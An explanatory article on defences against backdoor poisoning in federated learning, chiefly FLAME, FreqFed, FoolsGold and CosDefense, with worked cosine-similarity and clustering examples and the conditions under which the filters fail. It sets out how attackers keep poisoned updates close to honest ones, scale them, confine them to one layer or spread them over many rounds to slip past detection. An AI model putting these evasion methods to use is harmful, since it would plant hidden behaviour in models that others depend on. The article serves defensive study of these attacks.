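# Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning by cosine similarity: FLAME, FreqFed and the conditions under which they fail

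## Federated learning, backdoors and the angle between two updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or household devices. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and returns the trained copy to a central server, which averages the copies into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material but much of it is too private to collect.

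The server accepts models from machines it does not control, trained on data it never receives, and nothing forces a client to train honestly. A malicious client can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a mark chosen by the attacker. Some defences look for such clients by treating each returned model as an arrow in a space of very many dimensions and looking for arrows that point away from the majority. FLAME does this with the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while FreqFed uses only their low-frequency components. Both depend on malicious arrows pointing away from the majority, which happens only under some conditions.

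### One round of federated averaging

A round begins when the server picks some clients at random and sends each of them the current global model, G. The client splits its data into batches, small groups of examples that it processes together. For each batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and moves all the parameters a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets how far they move:

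$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here w is the parameters, b is the batch and ℓ is the error on that batch. A local epoch is one pass through all of the client's data. In one experiment by McMahan and colleagues, 20 epochs over 600 examples in batches of 50 took 240 steps. At the end, the client returns its local model W. The client's update is U = W − G, the sum of all the steps it took.

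The server then averages. In the original version a client with more data counts for more:

$$G_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{n_i}{n} W_i$$

K is the number of clients in the round, $n_i$ the number of examples on client i, and n the total. Federated averaging remains the most widely used way of combining models, according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers. The weights are a problem, though, because the server learns $n_i$ only from the client. As Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, point out, a malicious client can simply report a large number. Suppose nine honest clients hold 500 examples each and a tenth claims 40,500. The tenth client's model then makes up 90% of the new global model. Security papers therefore mostly give every client the same weight, and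 the formula becomes

$$G_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} W_i = G + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} U_i$$

Substituting G + U for W gives the right-hand form. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, averages updates in this way and multiplies the result by a further factor called the server's learning rate, which is different from η. "Learning rate" on its own means the client's learning rate.

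McMahan and colleagues averaged the parameters of pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error over the full training set than either network. Federated averaging meets the second condition because all clients in a round start from the same parameters. Comparing the directions of updates also depends on this shared start, since the five-thousandth parameter of one local model corresponds to the five-thousandth of another only because both were trained from the same G.

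Clients' data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client holds a random sample from one common pool, and non-IID otherwise. Non-IID data is the normal case, because one person's phone does not represent the population. Experimenters produce it artificially. Nguyen and colleagues divide their clients into ten groups, one for each class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images. They give each client a fixed fraction of images from its group's class, from 0% (fully mixed) to 100% (one class only). *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar scheme but reverses the scale, so that an "iid rate" of 1.0 means fully mixed and 0.0 means one class per client. Dao and colleagues draw each client's mixture from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions, where a smaller parameter α gives more lopsided mixtures.

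### What a backdoor is, and why accuracy does not show it

The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates poisoning attacks by what they damage. Availability attacks make a model worse on everything, while backdoor attacks make it wrong only on inputs that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the first example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as one target class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class.

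The stakes are higher when the target is DÏoT, an intrusion detector for household devices. DÏoT learns by federated training what a device's normal traffic looks like and flags anything else. In the simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, each client holds about three hours of traffic, some 2,000 to 3,000 packets. The attacker wants the shared model to accept packets from Mirai as normal. Mirai is malicious software that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras and assembles them into a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. Fereidooni and colleagues ran this attack for 12 types of device. Without a defence, the detector missed 98.5% of the botnet's packets on average but still handled 97.6% of ordinary inputs correctly. Filtering out the poisoned models restored the detector but raised its accuracy on ordinary inputs by only 0.7 percentage points, to 98.3%,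 so that accuracy gave little sign of the attack.

Those two percentages are the standard measures. Backdoor accuracy (BA) is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output, and main-task accuracy (MA) is the fraction of ordinary inputs that it handles correctly. A good defence lowers BA and leaves MA unchanged. BA can be above zero even without an attack. For one of the attacks they tested, Fereidooni and colleagues measured BA by adding a patch to every test image and counting how many the model labelled "ship". About a tenth of the images show ships anyway, and an unattacked model had a BA of 9.9%, so a defence that brings BA down to 10% on that test has removed the backdoor.

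The server usually cannot check returned models by running them on test inputs, because it has none. It receives the parameters in readable form, but the data stays with the clients. Keeping it there is the purpose of federated learning, and Dao and colleagues criticise defences that assume clean data on the server for contradicting that purpose. Even a clean test set would often not reveal a backdoor, because the attacker aims for a model that gives the usual answers on every input without the trigger, and only the attacker knows the trigger.

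Measurements mostly confirm that a backdoor can leave main-task accuracy almost unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues attacked a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. Its main-task accuracy was 22.7% without an attack and 22.6% with a backdoor that worked every time. On their traffic data, main-task accuracy stayed at 100%, and backdoor accuracy was also 100%. On CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.8%. Fereidooni and colleagues report a larger drop on CIFAR-10, from 76.4% to 57.4%, after several clients each planted part of a backdoor. Someone with a test set would notice that drop, but it was a side effect, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to avoid it.

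### Poisoned data and manipulated training

The attacker can tamper with the data or with the training. Data poisoning means adding bad examples to a client's dataset, such as pictures of a 30 km/h speed-limit sign labeled "80 km/h", or images with a trigger and a false label. The poisoned data rate (PDR) is the fraction of the client's training data that carries the backdoor. Dao and colleagues poison 20 of the 64 examples in each batch, a PDR of about 31%. If the attacker does nothing more, the client trains normally on this data, which determines the direction of its update.

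Model poisoning requires full control of the client. The attacker can then change the learning rate, the number of epochs or the training objective, or edit the parameters after training and before sending them. The server specifies a training procedure but receives only the parameters, so it can't check whether the client followed the procedure. This is a particular problem for defences that measure angles, because the attacker can manipulate the angle directly, for example by adding a term to the training objective that penalises distance from honest models.

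The number of clients an attacker controls matters as much as what those clients do. The malicious share (PMR, for poisoned model rate) is the fraction of clients in a round that belong to the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues and Fereidooni and colleagues both allow any share below one half, and they assume the attacker knows exactly how the server filters and combines models. Dao and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who controls 10% of all clients and knows neither the other clients nor the server's method. This is arguably closer to practice, where there can be very many clients. Their Reddit set-up has 83,293, of which 100 take part in each round. A defence that fails in their benchmark has therefore failed against the weaker attacker.

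### From a network to an angle

To compare two models by direction, the server first turns each into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer of a neural network has a matrix of weights, which connect its inputs to its outputs, and a list of biases, which are constants added to the outputs. The server joins all of these parameters into one list, in the same order for every client. For example, one of the digit recognisers of McMahan and colleagues takes images of 784 pixels and has two hidden layers of 200 units each and ten outputs. The first layer contributes 784 × 200 weights and 200 biases, the second 200 × 200 and 200, and the last 200 × 10 and 10, for a total of 199,210 numbers. The models in the FLAME experiments range from about 431,000 parameters for digits to about 20 million for Reddit.

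Two vectors are enough to define everything else. The length of U is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$\|U\| = \sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}$$

The dot product of U and U' multiplies the entries pair by pair and adds up the results:

$$U \cdot U' = \sum_k u_k u'_k$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths. It equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, however many dimensions they have. Cosine distance is one minus that:

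$$d(U, U') = 1 - \frac{U \cdot U'}{\|U\|\,\|U'\|}$$

The distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for vectors at a right angle and 2 for opposite ones.

The updates U = (3, 4) and U' = (4, 3) each have length √(9 + 16) = 5. Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, their cosine distance is 0.04, and the angle between them is about 16 degrees. If U' is instead (−4, 3), which also has length 5, the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0 and the cosine distance is 1.

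Multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change its cosine distance from another vector. The vector (40, 30) is ten times as long as (4, 3), but its cosine distance from (3, 4) is still 0.04, because the factor of ten appears in both the dot product and the length and cancels. The Euclidean distance, which is the length of the difference between two vectors, increases from 1.4 to about 45.

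The formula works for any two vectors, so one has to specify which two are compared. Update cosine is the cosine similarity of two updates, U and U', and weight cosine is that of two whole local models, W and W'. The two values generally differ for the same pair of clients. The wording in the papers is imprecise on this point. Nguyen and colleagues describe the angle between two "updates", but their formula uses the whole models.

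### Where a backdoored model can lie

Nguyen and colleagues treat each model as a vector and classify backdoored models by how they differ from benign ones in direction and length.

Some poisoned models lie at a large angle to the honest ones. This happens when the attacker trains heavily on the backdoor task, with a high poisoned data rate or many local epochs, and so moves the parameters far from where ordinary data would take them. For example, if the honest clients send (3, 4) and (4, 3), the attacker might send (−4, 3). Cosine distance is well suited to detecting such a vector.

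Other poisoned updates point in nearly the same direction as the honest ones but are much longer. The server divides each update by K when averaging, so an attacker multiplies an update by K beforehand to cancel the division. In the small example, (40, 30) is such a vector. Its cosine distances from the two honest vectors are 0.04 and 0, so the angles alone give no reason to reject it, but a limit on length catches it.

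The remaining backdoored models resemble honest ones in both direction and length. The attacker achieves this by constraining training to keep the model close to an honest one, or by scaling the finished model down. The attacker can work out how close is close enough without inside information, by training a second model on clean data and measuring the distance to it. FLAME has a separate component for each of the three types: a filter for large angles, clipping for large lengths, and random noise for models that neither removes. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the filter can find every backdoored model. An attacker with full control of a client controls both the angle and the length of its model, and can make the model, in their words, "arbitrarily hard to detect".

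## What a comparison of directions assumes

Rejecting a client because its update points the wrong way means inferring malice from an angle. The inference needs five premises:

1. Honest updates share enough direction to form one dense group. This rules out clients whose data differ so much that each pulls the model its own way.
2. Training on a backdoor turns an update away by more than honest updates differ among themselves. This rules out a backdoor that takes only a small change of direction, and an attacker who deliberately keeps the change small.
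3. Honest clients are the majority in the round. This rules out an attacker with half of the clients that the server happened to pick, whatever its share of the whole population.
4. The turn shows in one number computed over the whole vector. This rules out a backdoor confined to a few parameters out of millions.
5. Whatever passes the filter is too weak to plant the backdoor, or a later step neutralises it. This rules out small contributions that add up over many rounds.

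The FLAME and FreqFed papers state the assumption of an honest majority but leave most of the others implicit. Nguyen and colleagues write that FLAME makes no assumption about how the clients' data are distributed. That may be true of FLAME as a whole, because clipping and noise follow the filter, but it can't be true of the filter itself, which needs the honest updates to form a dense group. FreqFed has neither clipping nor noise, so in its case the fifth premise depends on the filter alone.

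### Signal, backdoor and noise

A small model shows how much the premises demand. Suppose that an honest update is the sum of two parts, and that a malicious client also trains on the ordinary task, so that its update has the same two parts plus a third:

$$U_i = s + n_i \qquad\qquad V_j = s + b + n_j$$

Here s is the shared signal, the change that ordinary training makes to every client's copy. The private noise n comes from a client's own data and the random order of its batches. The backdoor part b is the same for all malicious clients. We assume that all the parts are at right angles to one another, including the noise of different clients. This is a simplification for s and b, but it is reasonable for noise, because two random directions in p dimensions have a cosine of around 1/√p. For the CIFAR-10 network in the FLAME experiments, which has 2.7 million parameters, that is 0.0006.

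Right angles make the dot products easy, because every product of two different parts is zero. Two honest updates have only s in common, so their dot product is ‖s‖². Writing S, B and N for the squared lengths of s, b and n, the expected cosines are

$$\text{honest–honest:}\quad \frac{S}{S+N}$$

$$\text{honest–malicious:}\quad \frac{S}{\sqrt{(S+N)(S+B+N)}}$$

$$\text{malicious–malicious:}\quad \frac{S+B}{S+B+N}$$

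With S = 1, B = 1 and N = 0.1 these are 1/1.1 = 0.91, 1/√(1.1 × 2.1) = 0.66 and 2/2.1 = 0.95. The corresponding angles are about 25, 49 and 18 degrees, and a clustering algorithm should have no trouble telling the two groups apart. Other values are less kind to it:

| | S | B | N | honest–honest | honest–malicious | malicious–malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong backdoor, similar clients | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.952 |
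| Weak backdoor, similar clients | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Strong backdoor, dissimilar clients | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.167 |

When the backdoor is weak, an honest client's cosine with a malicious one is only 0.004 below its cosine with another honest one. Real cosines scatter around their expected values because no two clients have the same amount of signal and noise, and the scatter can easily exceed 0.004. The last row has the same gap, although the backdoor part is as long as in the first row. The honest updates in the last row have so much noise that they are nearly at right angles to one another, so the backdoor part barely lowers the cosine further.

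Dividing the honest–malicious cosine by the honest–honest one gives 1/√(1 + B/(S + N)). The second premise therefore depends on the size of the backdoor part relative to the whole honest update, including noise. For the cosine to fall by a tenth, B has to be about 23% of S + N.

The malicious pairs have the highest cosine in every row. This follows from the formulas whenever both kinds of client have the same amount of noise, because the malicious updates also share b. A rule that kept the densest group would therefore keep the attackers. The honest clients' only advantage is their number, so the third premise is indispensable. FLAME accepts only a group that contains more than half of the models. FreqFed's pseudocode keeps the largest group, whatever its size, so it could keep a malicious minority if the honest clients split into several smaller groups.

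The model also shows what the fourth premise excludes. Suppose that one layer holds a hundredth of the squared length of s and of n, and that the attacker puts the whole backdoor into that layer, with B = 0.01. Within the layer, the proportions match the table's first row, so the cosine is 0.91 between honest clients and 0.66 between an honest and a malicious one. Over the whole vector, they match the second row, and the cosines are 0.909 and 0.905. These are so close because 99% of the squared length of s and n lies in layers the backdoor does not change.

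As for the fifth premise, if m of the L accepted clients are malicious, the average of the accepted updates is s + (m/L)b plus averaged noise. With a weak backdoor part of length 0.1 and a fifth of the accepted clients malicious, each round moves the global model by 0.02 towards the backdoor. After 50 rounds the total is 1.0, the length of the strong backdoor part above, unless honest training undoes some of it. FLAME filters each round separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it can't detect this drift.

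Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME's filter both alone and with the later steps, clipping and noise. They had 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, and gave each malicious client a random poisoned data rate between 5% and 20%, so that the poisoned models filled the gap between benign and heavily poisoned ones. With the filter alone, none of the rejected models were malicious, and the backdoor worked every time. With clipping and noise added, only 5.7% of the rejected models were malicious, but backdoor accuracy was 0%. In this experiment, FLAME therefore satisfied the fifth premise through clipping and noise rather than through the filter.

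### Comparing updates and comparing whole models

The three formulas are for update cosine. Weight cosine behaves differently, above all when an attacker changes the length of an update. Multiplying U by a positive number c leaves update cosine as it was, because c cancels. The local model that belongs to the rescaled update is G + cU, which is not a multiple of G + U, so here nothing cancels. To see what happens instead, split each update into a part along G and a part U⊥ at a right angle to G. If the update is short compared with G, the part along G only makes the local model slightly longer or shorter. Scaled to length one, the local model is then approximately

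$$\frac{W}{\|W\|} \approx \frac{G + U_\perp}{\|G\|}$$

The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2 cos, so the cosine distance is half of it, and

$$1 - \cos(W, W') \approx \frac{\|U_\perp - U'_\perp\|^2}{2\,\|G\|^2}$$

Because the denominator is the same for all pairs in a round, weight cosine ranks pairs of clients by something very close to the Euclidean distance between their updates, which depends on length as much as direction. The approximation should improve as training goes on, since Nguyen and colleagues found on three datasets that honest updates get shorter in later rounds.

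Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let G = (100, 0), and let one client's update be U = (1, 1), so that its local model is (101, 1):

| Second client's update U' | Second local model W' | Update distance | Weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (101, −1) | 1 | 0.00020 |
| (5, −5) | (105, −5) | 1 | 0.00165 |
| (5, 5) | (105, 5) | 0 | 0.00071 |

Multiplying the second update by five leaves the update distance at 1 but makes the weight distance about eight times as large. The approximation gives 0.0018 instead of 0.00165 because an update of (5, −5) also lengthens the local model noticeably. In the last row, the two updates point in the same direction, but their weight distance is more than three times that of the perpendicular pair in the first row.

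The signal-and-noise model gives a similar result. Assume that s, b and n are all at right angles to G. The squared distances that determine weight cosine are then 2N = 0.2 between honest clients, B + 2N = 1.2 between an honest and a malicious one, and 0.2 again between malicious ones, so the malicious group is no longer tighter than the honest group. If the attacker multiplies its update by five, its squared distance from an honest one rises from 1.2 to 43.6, while the update cosine between them stays at 0.66. So a filter on whole models, unlike one on updates, can catch an attacker who boosts an update without changing its direction much. This sensitivity to length is a drawback when honest updates differ in length, for example because of different learning rates.

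Weight cosine can also lose precision in 32-bit arithmetic. If two updates differ by a thousandth of the length of G, the weight distance is 0.0000005. Ordinary 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so only about eight steps separate this distance from zero, even before rounding errors build up in a sum over millions of parameters. HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm in both defences, can handle small distances because it sets its own scale from how densely the points lie, but it cannot recover digits lost to rounding.

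### What the papers and the code compare

It is hard to tell whether FLAME and FreqFed use update cosine or weight cosine. FLAME's formula and pseudocode use the whole local models W, but Nguyen and colleagues justify cosine distance by saying that scaling up an update does not affect it, which is true of update cosine. It would be true of weight cosine only if the attacker scaled the global model G along with the update, and an attacker who wants to cancel the server's averaging scales the update alone.

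FreqFed has the same ambiguity. Fereidooni and colleagues describe a frequency analysis of "local model updates", but their pseudocode applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites numbers as a sum of cosine waves, to W. The transform is linear, so the transform of G + U is the transform of G plus the transform of U. G therefore still contributes to the low-frequency components that the server compares, and the cosine between models still differs from the cosine between updates. The ambiguity arguably matters more here than in FLAME, because FreqFed does not clip updates after filtering. If it compares updates, a boosted update in a nearly honest direction passes the filter and keeps its full length.

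Code does not settle whether FLAME compares whole models or differences. The GitHub user zhmzm has published an unofficial reimplementation of the defence by Nguyen and colleagues. Its README reports that the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 falls from 70.2% to 3.3% with IID data and from 70.5% to 7.2% with non-IID data, but these figures are for the defence as a whole and would be compatible with either filter. A reader of the code quotes its flattening function in a comment headed *TL;DR:在实现FLAME的聚类时包含了BN统计量* (roughly, "the FLAME clustering includes BN statistics"). The function joins all of a network's stored numbers into one vector and works equally well on whole models and on differences.

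"BN" in the comment stands for batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that keeps running averages of the mean and variance of a layer's inputs. The function skips a counter of batches but includes these averages in the comparison, although they are not trained parameters. They depend on the client's images, so two honest clients with different images can end up further apart in the comparison even if training moved their weights in the same direction.

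In a related defence, implemented in Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.clippedclustering*, part of a library for testing attacks and defences, the server clips the updates to a bound based on the median length so far, computes the cosine similarity of every pair of clipped updates, and then clusters them. Clipping only multiplies an update by a positive number, so computing the cosines before clipping would give the same values. The order would matter with weight cosine, which compares whole models. FLAME clips after clustering, so a filter on whole models would be affected by the update lengths that the attacker chose.

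Anyone who reimplements FLAME or FreqFed has to pick one version, and two benchmarks that use different versions may be testing different defences under the same name. This worry is plausible because Dao and colleagues found bugs in the official code of several backdoor attacks that made the attacks look more successful than they were.

### FoolsGold: similarity as the warning sign

Malicious updates are more alike than honest ones in every row of the first table, and one defence uses this similarity to detect them. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, consider an attacker who joins under many false identities, called sybils. In their demonstration, ten honest clients each hold images of a single handwritten digit, and the attacker holds images of 1s labelled as 7s. One malicious client causes the shared model to classify 35.9% of 1s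 as 7s, and two raise this to 96.2% because they outweigh the only honest client with images of 1s. An attacker who can add identities at will can become the majority, so a defence against sybils can't rely on the third premise.

The FoolsGold defence lowers the weight of clients whose updates are too similar to another client's. It uses cosine similarity rather than Euclidean distance because sybils can easily make their updates look different by changing the lengths, but changing the directions weakens the attack. The length of an honest update also depends on the client's own learning rate, which the server does not control.

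The signal-and-noise model can show how the weights arise. In an example where the honest clients have very different data (N = 10), the sybils share one poisoned dataset (N = 0.1), and S and B are 1 as before, the cosine is 0.09 between two honest clients, 0.95 between two sybils and 0.21 between an honest client and a sybil. The honest client therefore looks more like a sybil than like another honest client. FoolsGold corrects for this with a step that Fung and colleagues call pardoning. It takes each client's highest similarity to any other client, which is 0.21 for the honest client and 0.95 for the sybil, and multiplies the honest client's similarity to the sybil by the ratio 0.21/0.95. This lowers that similarity to 0.05, so the honest client's highest remaining similarity is the 0.09 it has with other honest clients.

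A client's provisional weight α is one minus its highest remaining similarity, which makes 0.91 for the honest clients and 0.05 for the sybils. FoolsGold divides all weights by the largest, so that the honest clients have 1 and the sybils still 0.05, and then stretches them apart with

$$\alpha \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + 0.5\right)$$

where κ is an adjustable constant, and anything below 0 or above 1 becomes 0 or 1. With κ = 1 the honest clients keep their full weight and the sybils get none.

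FoolsGold can also compare sums of each client's updates over all rounds so far. Batch noise differs from round to round and partly cancels in the sum, whereas the effect of a fixed malicious objective accumulates. If the noise is independent each time, its squared length relative to the signal's falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, so two sybils with S = 1, B = 1 and N = 10 would go from a cosine of 0.17 in one round to 0.95 after a hundred. Lasting differences between clients' data do not cancel, so honest clients' sums still point in different directions. Fung and colleagues left the history out of their main experiments, and the defence still stopped 990 sybils facing ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, because no other client was sending similar updates.

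It is unclear how well FoolsGold works when honest clients have similar data. With the cosines from the first row of the table, 0.91 for honest pairs and 0.95 for malicious ones, the same calculation gives honest clients a weight of 1 and malicious ones about 0.6, which would protect the model very little. However, when Fung and colleagues tested five sybils against ten honest clients, the attack never succeeded on more than 1% of its targets at any overlap between clients' data, from none to complete. Nguyen and colleagues found that FoolsGold removed the backdoor completely on the Reddit data, where users write very differently. But on CIFAR-10 with randomly mixed images, they found that backdoor accuracy was 100% and none of the models FoolsGold rejected was malicious.

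Differences between the two experiments probably explain this. Fung and colleagues trained on small batches, so even clients with the same kind of data sent noisy, dissimilar updates. In their deep networks, they also compared only the output layer, where a changed label has a direct effect. The attack in the FLAME experiments constrains training so that poisoned models stay close to honest ones. FoolsGold also relies on an assumption about the data, since it needs honest clients to be less similar to one another than the attackers are, whereas FLAME's filter needs honest clients to be similar.

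### CosDefense: comparing updates with the global model

The remaining possibility is to compare each client only with the global model. Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023), in *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, do this for the last layer only. They trained ten networks separately on non-IID digits and found that the last layers differed the most, presumably because the clients differed mainly in which digits they had. Comparing one layer also avoids some of the dilution that the fourth premise excludes, provided the attack is detectable in that layer.

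CosDefense computes the cosine between the last layer of a client's update, U, and the last layer of the global model, G. It is therefore not a weight-cosine filter, though it is easy to mistake for one. The server takes the absolute value of each cosine, rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and rejects every client whose score is not below the average. Like FoolsGold, CosDefense treats high similarity as the sign of an attacker, but it measures similarity to the current model. The rule always rejects at least one client, even when every client is honest, because the highest score can't be below the average.

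The score measures how much of an update lies along G, a component that has almost no effect on weight cosine. In the two-dimensional example, (1, 1), (1, −1) and (5, −5) all have a cosine of 0.71 with G, so CosDefense could not distinguish them. It works only if attackers' updates point along the existing weights and honest clients' updates point across them. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that honest clients' cosine falls as training converges because their updates get smaller. That can't be the whole reason, since shortening a vector does not change its cosine. Their measurements do show the average score rising sharply once an attack begins.

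The attack in those measurements was inner product manipulation, which tries to ruin the model by turning the averaged update against the direction of honest training. With 30% of clients malicious, final accuracy on handwritten digits was 83.4% with CosDefense and 9.8% without a defence, about the same as random guessing. The paper introduces CosDefense as a response to backdoor attacks but contains no test against one. A backdoor attacker who wants the model to keep working has no reason to turn the update against honest training.

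## How FLAME filters, clips and adds noise

Adding random noise to a model's parameters can destroy a backdoor, but enough noise to destroy a strong one also damages the model's ordinary predictions. Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME to need little noise. The server first filters out the models with the strongest backdoors and shortens the long updates, so the noise only has to remove what is left of the backdoors.

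In each round the server sends G to n clients, receives n local models, and takes six steps:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of local models.
2. It runs HDBSCAN on these distances and accepts the L models in the resulting cluster.
3. It computes the length of every client's update and takes the median as the clipping bound S. Rejected models count towards the median too.
4. It shortens each accepted update that is longer than S to the length S.
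5. It averages the L accepted models with equal weights.
6. For every parameter of the average it draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds it.

In formulas, steps 3 to 6 are

$$S = \operatorname{median}(\|U_1\|, \ldots, \|U_n\|)$$

$$W_i^{c} = G + U_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\|U_i\|}\right)$$

$$G_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{accepted}} W_i^{c} + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S$$

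The noise factor λ is 0.001 or 0.01 in the experiments. Clients train the noisy model in the next round.

### How HDBSCAN finds the majority

Unlike many clustering algorithms, HDBSCAN does not require the number of clusters, or the maximum distance between two points in a cluster, to be set in advance. It finds groups that persist over a wide range of distances and marks the points outside them as outliers. FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to n/2 + 1 (rounded down when n is odd), so only a majority can form a cluster.

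The other setting is the minimum number of samples, k, which FLAME sets to 1. HDBSCAN gives each point a core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It then replaces the distance between two points with the largest of the actual distance and their two core distances, which pushes isolated points further away. According to the documentation of hdbscan, the Python library whose implementation Nguyen and colleagues follow, this helps the clusters match the dense regions of the distribution the points come from. With k = 1 the correction has no effect, because two points can't be closer to each other than either is to its nearest neighbour, so FLAME clusters on the plain cosine distances.

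HDBSCAN next connects the points with a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all points with the smallest total distance. It then builds a hierarchy by adding these links from shortest to longest, with each link merging two groups into one.

Take seven clients. A to E are honest, but E has unusual data, and F and G are malicious and plant different backdoors. Suppose their cosine distances are:

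| | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| C | | | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| D | | | | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| E | | | | | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| F | | | | | | 0.60 |

Distances between updates might be this size. Those between whole models would be much smaller, but the clustering depends only on the ratios between distances.

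The spanning tree has the links A–B (0.05), B–C (0.06), C–D (0.07), D–E (0.18), A–F (0.40) and B–G (0.44). The first two links produce groups of two and three, which are too small because a majority of seven is four. The last four links each produce a large enough group, so there are four candidates, each contained in the next.

HDBSCAN chooses between them by stability. Nguyen and colleagues explain only that this value depends on the length of the link and the number of points, and that it favours the group with the most even density. A simple version takes one divided by the distance as a measure of density, and multiplies the size of the group by the range of densities over which it exists:

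| Group | Forms at | Grows at | Density range | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.07 | 0.18 | 8.73 | 34.9 |
| A to E | 0.18 | 0.40 | 3.06 | 15.3 |
| A to F | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| All seven | 0.44 | – | 2.27 | 15.9 |

The filter keeps the first group and rejects E, F and G as outliers. This removes both attackers, but also an honest client whose data happened to be different.

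### When no smaller group reaches a majority

A majority cluster always exists because the group of all n models is always a candidate. If no smaller group reaches n/2 + 1 models, FLAME accepts every model, including the malicious ones. This probably explains why Nguyen and colleagues saw FLAME accept all models when exactly half of the clients were malicious. With 50 honest and 50 malicious models, neither side reaches 51, and the first group that does may well be the one containing all 100 models.

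An implementation can behave differently, because the hdbscan library doesn't return a single all-embracing cluster by default. Its *API Reference* lists an option, allow_single_cluster, that permits one. FLAME needs such a cluster because two separate groups can't both hold a majority, so the hierarchy never splits into two valid clusters. With the default setting, the library would mark every model as an outlier, L would be 0, and the averaging step would divide by zero. A programmer has to switch the option on or write a rule for this case, which FLAME's pseudocode lacks. A rule that accepts every model would let an attack through, and one that skips the round would let an attacker stop the training. The unofficial reimplementation by the GitHub user zhmzm also requires hdbscan, so it faces the same choice.

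### Several backdoors at once

Some earlier defences fix the number of clusters. Auror, for example, uses the K-means algorithm to sort the models into two clusters and discards the smaller one, so it discards honest models in a round without an attack. It also fails against an attacker who sends two kinds of malicious model. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, one group of clients plants a backdoor and another sends random models as decoys. K-means puts the decoys into one cluster and everything else into the other, so the backdoored models are grouped with the honest ones.

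In general, if there are at least as many backdoors as clusters, the backdoor groups and the honest group together outnumber the clusters, so at least two groups must share one by the pigeonhole principle. These could be two backdoor groups, but the attacker controls how far apart its own models lie and can try to arrange them so that one of its groups shares a cluster with the honest clients.

FLAME rejects models outside the majority, so it does not have to sort the attackers into groups. In the example, F and G are further from each other than from any honest client, but both are outside the majority. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on network traffic from household devices with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. They divided the 40 among one, two, four or eight backdoors, so that as few as five clients planted each. Backdoor accuracy was 0% every time, and the reported rates are consistent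 with FLAME rejecting all 40 malicious models and two honest ones. FLAME also stopped the attack when each of the 40 clients planted four backdoors at once.

### A filter for strong backdoors only

Nguyen and colleagues designed the filter to remove only models at a large angle to the majority. They expect these models to affect the global model most. A stricter filter would also reject more honest models, so they use clipping and noise against weaker backdoors.

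Nguyen and colleagues object to tests of FLAME's filter alone. In 2022, Xu and colleagues claimed that their attack on networks for graph data could bypass FLAME. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Xu's group had implemented only the clustering and has since corrected the claim. The objection is fair for FLAME, but it also means that FLAME's success is weak evidence for detection by cosine distance unless an experiment reports what the filter did on its own.

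### Clipping at the median

Suppose the seven updates have the following lengths:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 10 |

The median length is 2.2, so S = 2.2. Of the four accepted updates, only D's is longer, and FLAME multiplies it by 2.2/2.4 ≈ 0.92. If B were an attacker who had scaled its update to a length of 20 without changing its direction, a filter on updates would still accept it. The median would then be 2.4, and clipping would shorten B's update by a factor of about eight.

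A fixed bound works poorly because honest updates become shorter during training. On the traffic data, a fixed bound of 0.5 reduced both backdoor and main-task accuracy to 0%. With a bound of 10, backdoor accuracy was 100% when at least 35% of a malicious client's data was poisoned. Using the median as the bound kept backdoor accuracy at 0% and main-task accuracy high.

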